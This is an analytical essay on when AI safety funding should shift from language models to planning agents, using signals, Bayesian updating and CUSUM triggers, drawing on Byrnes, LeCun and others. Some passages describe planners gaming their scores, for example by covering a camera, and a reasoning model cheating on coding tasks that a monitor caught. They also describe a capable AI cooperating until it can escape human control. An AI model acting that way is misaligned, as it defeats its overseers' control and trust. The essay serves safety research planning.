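# When to move AI safety research toward planning agents: which signals to watch and how funders could commit to act on them

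## Language models, planning agents and the research each one needs

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious unintended harm. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some researchers expect the most capable future systems to be planning agents instead. These programs would use a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, compare those results with a stated objective, and act on the plan that scores best. If these researchers are right, only part of today's safety work will apply to the most capable systems, and funders and research leaders will have to decide when to shift their efforts. Moving early takes effort away from language models that companies are deploying now, but a delay could leave planning agents without a body of safety research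 or the people to produce it.

### How developers train a language model and turn it into an agent

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. This method, called autoregressive training, adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next; in symbols, it maximizes the sum of log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over all positions *t* in the text. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, Yann LeCun (2026) put a typical training set at about 30 trillion tokens, or 90 trillion bytes. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, is a leading advocate of planning agents and now builds them at his company AMI Labs. He compared this figure with the data a four-year-old has received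 through the eyes, which he estimated at 110 trillion bytes, to argue that human-level AI needs data from the real world, not only text.

Developers train the model further to make it an assistant, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as a software test.

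A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly. Each time, the program gives the model an instruction and a record of events so far, and the model writes a request to use a tool such as a browser or a code editor. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record. Current agents often write out a plan and its expected consequences before acting, so LeCun goes too far when he describes such an agent as a direct mapping from situation to action, with no way to imagine what the action will do. Still, the basic design has no separate component for predicting outcomes, and no explicit objective that a search uses to compare them.

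### How a planning agent chooses

Researchers use "world model" for several different things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on the term. It recounted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's division of world models into renderers, which generate images; simulators, which predict changes of state; and planners, which propose actions. A planning agent needs a learned model that predicts how its actions will change the environment. A model that generates attractive video but wrongly predicts the effect of pushing an object is of little use to an agent deciding whether to push it.

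LeCun's name for his version is objective-driven AI. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. An encoder turns the camera image into a representation, a list of numbers that stands for the current state. The planner proposes a sequence of movements. The world model takes the current representation and the first movement and outputs a predicted next representation, which goes back in with the second movement, and so on to the end of the sequence. A cost function then scores the predicted final state by its distance from the goal, while guardrail terms add cost for states the designer wants to avoid along the way, such as a hand moving fast near someone's face. The planner changes the sequence, scores it again, and keeps the cheapest one it finds. As a minimization over action sequences:

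$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{T-1}} \; C(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,G_k(s_t), \qquad s_0=\mathrm{Enc}(o), \quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

Here *o* is the current observation, Enc is the encoder, and *f* is the world model. The representation of the state at step *t* is *s*ₜ, which *f* predicts for every step after the first. The action at step *t* is *a*ₜ, and the planner looks ahead *T* steps. *C* is the task cost, *G*ₖ is one of *K* guardrail costs, and *w*ₖ is the weight the designer gives it. A designer who wants an absolute limit can instead discard every plan for which any *G*ₖ exceeds a threshold.

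In the DINO-WM experiments that LeCun presented, the goal is an image, and *C* is the distance between the predicted final representation and the representation of that image. The planner can search for actions by trial or, if *f* is differentiable, by computing which small change to each action would lower *C*. LeCun traces this second method to optimal-control work from 1962. A robot often carries out only the first few actions of its plan, observes the result and plans again, which engineers call model-predictive control.

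Long tasks need planning at more than one level. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The upper level minimizes distance to Paris and sets the subgoal of reaching the airport. The level below breaks that subgoal into going down to the street and taking a taxi. Upper levels predict further ahead in less detail, and each level has its own guardrails.

Some systems with a world model are not planning agents. In these, the developer uses the world model to train another network, which learns a policy (a rule for acting) from simulated experience and then acts without using the world model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that such a policy can still retain the world model's biases.

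### Why search finds the model's mistakes

In an invented example, a planner chooses among plans A, B and C, whose true costs are 5, 6 and 9. Its world model predicts the costs of A and B correctly but wrongly predicts a cost of 2 for C. Because of this one error, the planner chooses C, the worst plan, whose true cost is 4 higher than A's.

The opposite mistake would have done less damage. If the model had put A at 12 and the others at their true values, the planner would have taken B and lost 1. If it had put C at 7 instead of 9, nothing would have changed. An error that makes a good plan look bad removes one option, but an error that makes a bad plan look good decides the outcome, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The same effect occurs in auctions when the winner is the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

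Searching more plans makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an independent 1 percent chance that a model wildly overestimates how well each plan will turn out. The chance of at least one such error is about 3 percent among three plans, 63 percent among 100, and nearly 100 percent among 1,000. A planner that compares many plans could therefore choose a bad one most of the time, even if its model is right about 99 percent of them.

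This is why Wang and colleagues argue that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. They propose looking for "decision-critical" errors, which change a safety-relevant comparison such as which plan ranks first or whether a plan is allowed. Designers can also add a penalty for uncertain predictions. In the three-plan case, any penalty above 3 on plan C would raise its score above 5, so the planner would choose A again. The penalty works only if the model's uncertainty estimates are high where its predictions are wrong, and Wang and colleagues note that these estimates can become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data.

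The survey follows a prediction through six stages: data, internal state, predicted dynamics, evaluation and planning, action, and feedback into later learning. Its search covered work available through September 2026 and found few studies that traced the whole chain from a faulty prediction to its consequence. The total of 163 includes related work on control and perception, so it is not the number of studies on the safety of planning agents.

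### Wrong objectives, corrupted signals and side effects

A perfect world model would not make a planning agent safe, because the planner minimizes the cost function somebody wrote, which may differ from what that person wanted. This problem is central to Steven Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which considers a hypothetical AI modeled on the brain. This AI would plan with a world model and take its goals from a reward function, which programmers could write however they like. Byrnes writes that nobody knows what reward function would make a very capable system care whether people live or die. The same search produces both clever solutions that the designer failed to think of and loopholes in the specification, and Byrnes sees no principled line between the two.

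A planning agent can also exploit the signal that measures its success. A cleaning robot whose cost function counts the dirt visible to its camera can lower the count by cleaning or by covering the lens. If the world model correctly predicts that covering the lens brings the count to zero, and this takes less effort than cleaning, the planner will choose it. Because the prediction is correct, a better world model would help the planner find the trick sooner. Wang and colleagues list "score manipulation" among the failures of the evaluation and planning stage.

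Planning agents can also cause side effects that their cost functions don't account for. If the cost function for delivering a parcel measures only speed, a route through a flower bed scores as well as any other of equal length. The designer can add a guardrail to protect plants, but only after anticipating the problem. Such omissions become more serious over long horizons, since money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. The tendency of very different goals to lead to these same intermediate aims is called instrumental convergence. Byrnes expects it in systems with preferences about the distant future, because they have time to benefit from gaining more options. He does not think it inevitable for every motivation, but he expects developers who avoid preferences about the distant future to lose out to competitors who do not.

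### Do guardrails make the design controllable?

LeCun's lecture lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of agents built on world models, and in his design every output comes from a search subject to guardrails. The claim has some basis, because a language model's good behavior is a tendency instilled by training, which an unusual prompt may defeat, whereas an objective-driven agent's planner applies the constraint each time the agent acts. The designer can read the constraint, change its weight, and have the planner reject a plan before the agent carries it out.

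The objection is that someone must still specify the guardrails correctly. "Do not hit a person" is easy to write as a distance between two objects, but "Do not mislead a customer" is harder to specify, and a general-purpose agent would need many constraints like it. If a guardrail is a weighted term in the planner's objective, the planner will also break it when the task term is large enough.

Even a well-written guardrail can check only the predicted state. LeCun sees his preferred models' ability to ignore irrelevant and unpredictable detail as a strength, but someone has to decide what is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues observe that two situations can look identical for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. They describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner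 selects it, and the robot may have no time to stop. A guardrail that checks the distance to obstacles would register no violation, because the predicted path is clear.

LeCun asserts the safety property in a single line of his slides and reports no test of it. The design does give safety researchers two specific things to study, the terms *G*ₖ and the accuracy of *f* where those terms matter. Whether that makes a planning agent easier to control than a language model is an open empirical question.

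### Which language-model safety methods would carry over

Methods that treat the agent as a closed box have the best prospects because they do not depend on how it chooses its actions. They include limiting its permissions, running it in an isolated environment, monitoring what it does and keeping the ability to stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. Robotics has a similar method called shielding, in which a monitor blocks or corrects actions that break an explicit rule. A shield can prevent an accident but leave the fault in the agent's model undiagnosed.

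Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its failures, should carry over to planning agents, but the attacks would change. Testers of language models mostly write prompts, while testers of a planner would look for states, sensor readings and objectives that lead the search to a bad plan. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, may carry over in part, since a world model is also a neural network and researchers can test whether it still represents a hazard. Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability because a capable system's world model might hold millions of entries and keep changing as the system learns, and a firm that paused to inspect each change could lose to one that did not.

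The methods that shape a language model's conduct are harder to transfer to planning agents. Byrnes attributes language models' more or less sensible obedience to their imitation of human text, and argues that this benefit will not extend to agents that find their own solutions by planning toward a reward. One component that seems transferable is the network that developers train to predict people's preferences, which could serve as a planner's cost function. But the planner would search directly for plans that the network scores well, and so would find the network's errors just as it finds errors in the world model.

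Researchers can read a language model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. This method would have no direct equivalent for a planning agent, because its intermediate steps are lists of numbers. Researchers could instead inspect the states the agent predicts and the score it gives each one, provided they can translate both into terms a person understands.

The two designs may not be as separate as the discussion above assumes. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argued that developers would probably combine early versions of any new approach with language models. The more they do this, the more of the current research will stay useful.

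### How the field divides its effort now

In the same essay, Byrnes estimates that "probably >95%" of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The figure is a guess about people's beliefs, not a count of research projects. As support, he says that nearly all the staff of the large laboratories, funders and institutes belong to this group, and that he scrolled through 20 posts on a research forum before finding one that was not based on language models. He uses "LLM" broadly, to include models that handle images, use tools and undergo further training. He adds that many in the group would agree, if asked, that AI methods might change, but would answer every other question as though they won't.

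Actual counts exist, though none has a category for planning agents. The nearest categories are these.

| Source | What it counts | Nearest categories | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Agent foundations: 37 | 1.7% |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | About 600 full-time technical posts | Reinforcement-learning safety: 29; brain-like AI: 1 | About 5% |
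| Arb Research | About 800 links in a review of 2025 | Reinforcement-learning safety: 11; brain-like AI: 6; guaranteed-safe AI: 5 | About 3% |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 percent of the safety papers. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, is at most related to planning-agent safety. The classification puts robustness work on narrow systems in a different class, which probably includes much of the research on safe robots.

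*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) describes its staffing figures as intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The 29 posts are the total for three university groups, each given a single label for all its work. Arb Research (2025) spent about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, and a commenter found invented paper titles in one entry. The review lists 57 outputs on red-teaming and 44 on sparse coding, a single interpretability technique, compared with 11 on the safety of reinforcement learning, and these differences are large enough to hold despite some error.

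Broader definitions of safety research give a different picture. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, reports that a significant portion of safety papers concern safe reinforcement learning, judging by the frequency of terms such as "agent" and "explore". Much of that work trains policies that never plan with a world model, but the answer still depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. For companies, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 safety and reliability papers on generative AI up to March 2025, concentrated in testing and alignment. It called work on the safety of agents, mostly language-model agents, "notably absent". The Singapore priorities have since been joined by a companion report on agents. The priorities cover general-purpose AI, including models that output robot actions, but exclude narrow systems such as self-driving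 cars, which account for much of the practical experience with planning.

A few percent is thus a reasonable estimate of the share of research on planning agents in the part of the field that calls itself AI safety, though the true share could be half or double that. A share this small doesn't prove that the work is neglected, and it may even be too large if language models lead to the most capable systems.

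### The decision

Funders could change the division through the grants and fellowship places they control, and the heads of research groups and company safety teams could change it through staff time and computing power. They could move these resources toward methods for specifying costs and guardrails, tests for exploitation of model errors, and ways to measure side effects. The shift need not be large. Raising this work's share of 600 technical posts from 5 to 10 percent would mean about 30 more people working on it.

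Deciding when to move is harder, because waiting for certainty uses up the time in which new research could help. A leading indicator is an observation that tends to come before a change, early enough to act on. It becomes a trigger when funders attach a threshold and a promised action to it. One candidate indicator is a matched comparison, which tests planning agents and language-model agents on the same tasks with similar data, computing power and human help. The lead time is the interval between the signal and the change it predicts, and the response time is how long funders and researchers need to decide, hire, train and produce usable work. A trigger can be met when no shift follows (a false alarm), or a shift can happen without the trigger being met first (a miss). Funders can prepare for misses by maintaining a standing program, a small research effort on planning-agent safety that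 continues regardless of the signals. Beyond that minimum, funders would move money and fellowship places, and research leaders would move staff and computing power, from language-model safety to planning-agent safety when a trigger is met, provided its expected lead time is at least as long as their response time.

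## What a signal must do to be worth acting on

Plans for AI safety usually rest on an assumption about how developers will build AI. In AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), a podcast interview, Albanie explained that Google DeepMind's plan assumes "current paradigm continuation", meaning that frontier development will look much the same, at least in the near term. A funder who shares this assumption needs a way to notice when it has failed. To be worth acting on, a signal must be more likely when a shift is coming than when none is, and it must arrive early enough for people to respond. It must also measure something specific to planning agents and be hard for interested parties to produce at will.

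### How far a signal should move an estimate

Suppose a funder sees a 10 percent chance that the most capable systems will become planning agents. The figure is invented, though Byrnes reports that many alignment researchers see a greater than 10 percent chance of a related scenario, in which people invent a powerful form of AI that does not involve language models. Suppose also that a planning agent has a 60 percent chance of winning a particular matched comparison if the shift is coming, and a 20 percent chance if it is not.

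Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain the shift, and 60 of those show the signal. The other 900 contain no shift, but 180 of them show the signal anyway. A funder who sees it is therefore in one of 240 futures, of which 60 contain the shift, so the estimate rises from 10 to 25 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{shift}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{no shift}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.60}{0.20}=\frac{1}{3}$$

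The factor 0.60/0.20, or 3, is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. If the planning agent does not win, the ratio is 0.40/0.80, or one half, and the estimate falls to about 5 percent.

A second signal of the same strength triples the odds again, to 1 to 1, and brings the estimate to 50 percent. This holds only if the signals are independent, meaning that seeing one does not make the other more likely once we know whether a shift is coming. Real signals often share a cause. A striking benchmark result may attract investment, press coverage and revised forecasts, and a funder who treats all four as separate signals counts one event four times. Suppose the second signal follows the first 80 percent of the time if a shift is coming and 60 percent of the time if not. Its likelihood ratio is then only 1.33, and it raises the estimate from 25 to 31 percent. If the second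 signal always followed the first, the estimate would stay at 25 percent.

The same arithmetic shows why a signal that measures the wrong thing isn't useful. Generated video, for instance, could improve at the same rate with or without a shift. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the funder's estimate should stay at 10 percent however good the video looks.

Gaming weakens a signal by making it more common when no shift is coming. Developers attract investors by appearing to have the next approach, and research groups that would receive the new money have a reason to want the trigger met. If such pressure raised the signal's false-positive rate from 20 to 50 percent, seeing the signal would raise the estimated chance of a shift only from 10 to 12 percent. This can happen without anyone cheating. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace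 language models describes the work in terms that appeal to safety researchers, such as "controllability" and "robustness", and he thinks they are generally sincere. A threshold is safer if it depends on tests that outsiders run on tasks the developer has not seen.

### When moving effort pays

How high the estimate must go depends on what the effort would achieve in each case. Suppose a unit of effort on planning agents is worth 4 if the shift comes and nothing otherwise, while a unit on language models is worth 1 if the shift does not come and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of a shift, moving one unit gains 4*p* on average and gives up 1 − *p*. It pays when *p* is above 20 percent. For any ratio *r* between the two values, the threshold is

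$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

A ratio above 1 is plausible because few people work on planning agents, and early results tend to come more easily in a neglected subject. The threshold would be 50 percent at a ratio of 1 and 10 percent at a ratio of 9.

"Nothing otherwise" is too harsh, since methods such as monitoring and limited permissions should work on both kinds of agent. Let *c* be the value that a unit of language-model work keeps if the shift comes, and *d* the value of a unit of planning-agent work if it does not. The threshold becomes

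$$p^*=\frac{1-d}{(1-d)+(r-c)}$$

With *r* still at 4, the threshold rises to 25 percent if language-model work is just as useful after a shift (*c* = 1, *d* = 0). It falls to 11 percent if planning-agent work is worth half a unit without a shift (*c* = 0, *d* = 0.5). A funder therefore learns as much about when to move by studying which methods transfer as by refining the forecast.

Some people are already above all of these thresholds. Byrnes expects language models never to reach superintelligence, so he doesn't need a trigger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to him in the essay's comments, put the chance that language models will be the main route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 65 percent, if AGI arrives before 2035. That leaves about 35 percent for all other routes, including planning agents. A trigger is most useful to a funder who is now below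 the threshold but could cross it in response to evidence that might realistically appear.

### Why the move should be partial

The threshold formula treats every unit of effort as equally productive, so it recommends moving everything at 21 percent and nothing at 19. Research has diminishing returns: the first few people on a problem usually find more per head than the next hundred. One simple way to represent this is to let results grow with the square root of effort, so that four times the people produce twice the results. If *x* is the share of effort on planning agents, the funder maximizes

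$$4p\sqrt{x}+(1-p)\sqrt{1-x},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{(4p)^2}{(4p)^2+(1-p)^2}$$

For the invented signals above, the best shares are these.

| Evidence | Probability of a shift | Best share on planning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Funder looked, no signal | 5% | 5% |
| Funder has not yet looked | 10% | 16% |
| One signal | 25% | 64% |
| Two independent signals | 50% | 94% |

If the chance of a shift to planning agents is 20 percent, the best split between research on them and other safety work is now even. Some work on planning agents is worth doing even if the chance is much lower, which is one justification for a standing program. On these assumptions, the few percent that the field currently spends on planning agents would suit someone who puts the chance of a shift at about 5 percent.

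The exact shares depend on the curve. If results grow with the logarithm of effort, the best share rises from 31 percent at a probability of 10 percent to 57 percent at 25 percent, a smaller change than under the previous curve. Both curves also assume that even a tiny program produces something. But a group may need half a dozen people and a shared set of test systems before it achieves anything, and a funder who cannot afford that minimum might do better to spend nothing until the probability estimate rises.

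### Reading a signal every quarter

Funders will check their signals repeatedly, and a shift could begin at any time. After years without a signal, the calculation above would put the chance of a shift close to zero, although quiet years say little about whether a change has just begun. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, a standard method in industrial quality control, deals with this by keeping a running score:

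$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{P(x_t\mid\text{shift})}{P(x_t\mid\text{no shift})}\right)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the reading at time *t*, either signal or no signal, and the score starts at zero. Each reading adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the running example, a signal adds ln 3, or 1.10, and no signal adds ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score never falls below zero, and the funder raises the alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold.

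With a threshold of 2, two signals in a row bring the score to 2.20 and raise the alarm. If a quiet quarter separates them, the score goes from 1.10 to 0.41 to 1.50, and the funder waits. Without the floor at zero, ten quarters with no signal would leave the score at −6.9, and the funder would need nine signals in a row to reach the threshold.

A lower threshold raises the alarm sooner but also causes more false alarms. The averages below are based on the same invented probabilities, with one reading each quarter and a score that starts at zero.

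| Alarm threshold | Average time to a false alarm if no shift is coming | Average time to an alarm once a shift is under way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any single signal) | 5 readings, or 15 months | 1.7 readings, or 5 months |
| 2 | 29 readings, or about 7 years | 4.4 readings, or 13 months |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 makes false alarms almost six times rarer but gives eight months less warning. This is probably worthwhile if a false alarm means breaking up language-model teams and rebuilding them a year later, but it is a bad choice if the eight-month delay makes the response too late.

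CUSUM also treats the readings as independent. If a single strong system stays at the top of a benchmark for two quarters, the rule will count it twice, so each reading should cover only new systems or new tests. A harder problem is that the 60 and 20 percent would have to come from judgment, because AI has been through too few changes of method for anyone to estimate either figure precisely.

### Lead time, response time and the case for a standing program

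If a funder needs six months to decide, a year to hire, a year to train the new people and 18 months to get usable research from them, its response takes 48 months. A signal that becomes more frequent five years before the shift would give this funder too little time, because CUSUM with a threshold of 2 takes 13 months on average to detect the increase, leaving only 47 months to respond.

A standing program shortens the response because it already has supervisors, test systems and a list of problems. Suppose it cuts the response time from four years to two, and that the time left after an alarm is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five years. A funder starting from nothing would be ready in two of these five cases, and a funder with a program in four. If only 60 percent of shifts set off an alarm, the chance of being ready is 24 percent without the program and 48 percent with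 it. When no alarm comes, only the funder with a program has any results.

Whether the program is worth funding depends on how valuable it is to be ready for a shift. With a 10 percent chance of a shift, the extra 24 points of readiness make a difference in 2.4 percent of futures. If the program takes 3 percent of the budget, the funder loses 3 percent of the results on language models in the 90 percent of futures without a shift, an average loss of 2.7 percent. The program is therefore justified if being ready for a shift is worth at least 1.1 times everything the language-model budget would achieve without one. Counting the value of the program's own research would lower that threshold. The main argument against the program is that people who start before anyone knows the design may spend years on the wrong problems.

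### Byrnes's case for almost no warning

Byrnes would consider these lead times far too generous. He guesses that once a new approach does anything impressive that bears on general intelligence, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He expects this to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all, since a single training run might pass both points. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. Even with the full two years, the funder that takes four years to respond would be two years late, and a standing program that cut the response to two years would leave no margin.

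Byrnes sees the human cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across its surface, and that algorithm was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that a fairly simple design for general intelligence must exist, though nobody has found it. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but a brain-like system would have to build up its abilities without that help. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. On this view, most of the difficulty comes before the system can do anything that a language model cannot. The methods that bring it to human level should soon take it further, because developers can add neurons, increase the speed and run many copies.

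If he is right, most of the evidence a trigger could rely on would never appear. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system, so developers would not need to build data centers first. They would have little need for revenue and would rather improve the system than release it, so there might be no product to observe. He expects that before the breakthrough the approach will look like probabilistic programming does today, with a few benchmark wins, some niche commercial uses and a small group of enthusiasts. A funder could set a trigger at that level, but many methods that lead nowhere would also set it off.

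Byrnes calls these numbers guesses, and he declines to argue in the essay for his belief that language models will fall short. The brain's existence supports the claim that a compact learning algorithm is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how many years of partial successes would come before a complete one.

### The replies

Greenblatt answers that a weak version of any new approach will come before the strong one. He expects developers to run it first on very large clusters, because early versions will use computing power inefficiently. He argues that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If he is right, unusual spending on computing power would be a usable signal. He also disputes the inference that a simple approach would be developed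 quickly. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years to work it out.

The two also disagree about how much warning to expect based on games. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, and Greenblatt estimates that an AlphaZero-style system needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player. How long that increase would take depends on how much computing power the first working version uses. Byrnes expects developers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-center chip. A 300-fold increase would then require 3,000, which a large company could find quickly among the chips it already has. If the first working version already fills a data center, the same increase would take years of construction.

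Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm may combine about 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found only some of them would then already have a partly capable system. Byrnes replied that a partial system would do nothing that language models cannot already do, and so would attract no attention. A third participant added that engineers who copy a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they fit the last piece. They disagree about whether an incomplete version would beat language models at anything people care about. Matched comparisons could detect such an advantage while the approach was still obscure, if someone ran them on systems that did not yet look important.

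Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s or equivalent goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10 percent chance to a sudden jump, before AI can fully automate AI research, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, and he thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate that possibility. He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual change, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. That would lower someone's credence in Byrnes's view from 50 percent to 33, but from 90 percent only to 82. Most of the money has gone into language models, so it is weak evidence about how a different approach would develop.

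Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is even further from Byrnes's view. It argues that AI has its impact when better methods are turned into applications that spread through the economy, and that each stage limits how fast this can happen. If so, a trigger tied to methods would come well before the effects. But the essay aims to state a worldview and does not answer objections point by point, so it gives a funder little reason to rule out Byrnes's scenario.

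A funder who cannot settle the question can give each side some weight. If a third of possible shifts come with no useful warning, as Byrnes expects, the chance of being ready in the earlier example falls from 48 to 32 percent with a standing program and from 24 to 16 percent without one. The trigger is still worth having, but more of the preparation has to happen before it fires.

### Can the work wait until the design is known?

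Byrnes had a related disagreement with Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind who earlier co-founded the AI company Vicarious. It began when Byrnes responded in writing to *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, The Trajectory's podcast interview with George. The two agree on an unusual amount. Both expect the most capable AI to use something like the algorithm of the human cortex. George compares language models to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers.

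George suggested that AI will develop gradually, and that people will notice problems as they arise and adapt. Byrnes replied that development may well be gradual, but that almost nobody will be watching for most of it. He gave George himself as an example, since George's algorithms probably hold the record on a benchmark or two while he works in relative obscurity. Byrnes thinks the important period is between when a new approach causes problems that everyone can see and when it can escape human control for good, which might be a couple of years or no time at all. He also doesn't expect small incidents to give warning of large ones. People who plan a coup usually wait until they can win, and a capable system with bad aims could likewise cooperate until it had enough power.

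He also thinks that understanding the algorithm would not make good motivations easier to design, because researchers can learn how a system models the world without learning what goals it should have. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never develop any concern for others. Byrnes concludes that work on motivation can start now and should come before the work that would complete the world model.

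His argument is convincing for objectives, since any planning agent will need one and researchers can already study how planners exploit badly written cost functions. It is weaker for errors in the world model, because how developers build and train the model determines where those errors occur and whether the system's uncertainty estimates reveal them. A standing program could therefore study objectives and side effects, and practice finding model errors in today's small planners. The money released by a trigger would then go to problems that only a particular design can reveal.

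## How much warning earlier changes in AI gave

AI developers have changed their main method three times since 2012, first to deep learning, then to large language models, and then to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Three cases are too few to estimate probabilities from, but they show how much lead times have varied and how quickly safety researchers followed. A false alarm in July 2025 shows how similar evidence can mislead.

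### Three changes of method

In October 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network learned its own visual features, which engineers had designed by hand for earlier programs. By the 2014 contest almost every team used a similar network. One group had shown by the end of 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make such a network mislabel it, but safety researchers took longer to produce a widely read agenda for the safety of machine learning. The first, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, appeared in June 2016.

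Language models gave more warning. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. They built it for translation, and it can relate words directly however far apart they are in a text. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months language models dominated the industry's plans. A few safety researchers at OpenAI had published experiments on language models by September 2019, and many more began working on them in 2021 and 2022.

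The third change was much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. By the end of March 2025 DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google had all released reasoning models of their own. According to *AI in 2025*, a review of the year, models from the largest training runs lost out to models with apparently smaller runs and better training afterward. The review attributes the lack of very large models mainly to the cost and hardware needed to run them. OpenAI published a safety method for reasoning models in December 2024. In March 2025 its researchers showed that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on coding tasks by reading what it wrote.

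| Change | First usable signal | Method dominant | Lead time | Safety researchers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | ImageNet result, October 2012 | 2014, in image recognition | About 2 years | June 2016 |
| Large language models | Transformer, June 2017, or GPT-3, May 2020 | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months, or 2 years 6 months | A few in 2019, many in 2021–2022 |
| Reasoning models | o1 preview, September 2024 | March 2025 | 6 months | December 2024 to March 2025 |

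The dates of dominance are judgments, and someone else might date the first two changes a year earlier or later. Using these dates, a funder who needed four years to respond would have been two years late for deep learning and, counting from GPT-3, 18 months late for language models. With a standing program that cut the response time to two years, the funder would have been just in time for deep learning and six months early for language models.

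Neither funder would have been ready for reasoning models, yet safety researchers published work on them within three months. They could move quickly because reasoning models were still language models, which the same people could study with the same tools. Some had been studying since 2023 whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Response time therefore depends on how much of the existing work still applies. A planning agent whose intermediate steps are lists of numbers would require more new methods than o1 did.

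The date when a method becomes dominant is also an imperfect guide to when safety research becomes urgent. Being two years late for deep learning mattered little, because the image classifiers of 2014 could do only limited harm. A method that displaces today's language models would have to outperform systems that can already write software and carry out cyberattacks, so a similar delay would be more dangerous.

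### Choosing the first signal in hindsight

The table makes the signals look better than they were because it starts from the methods that succeeded. In 2017, the transformer paper showed a better way to translate, but nothing in its results pointed to a general assistant, and plenty of other work looked at least as important. Later that year, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped build the winning ImageNet network, and two colleagues published work on capsule networks, which attracted great interest but never displaced ordinary neural networks.

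Games were an even stronger distraction. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by searching through possible moves. DeepMind's planning program MuZero followed in 2019. If a funder in 2015 had chosen a win over a top Go player as the trigger for moving money to planning agents, the trigger would have been met within a year or so. But language models took the lead instead, and a funder who had moved most of the safety budget to game-playing planners would have had to move it back.

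Almost nobody could therefore have used the full 65 months between the transformer and ChatGPT to prepare. The 30 months from GPT-3 to ChatGPT are a fairer estimate of the warning, because GPT-3's range of abilities was already visible. Even that figure depends on hindsight, since many informed people saw GPT-3 and did not expect anything like ChatGPT. An observer can always find an earlier signal for a change that happened, such as the improvement deep networks brought to speech recognition before 2012. But a rule sensitive enough to catch these early signs would also have raised a false alarm over capsule networks.

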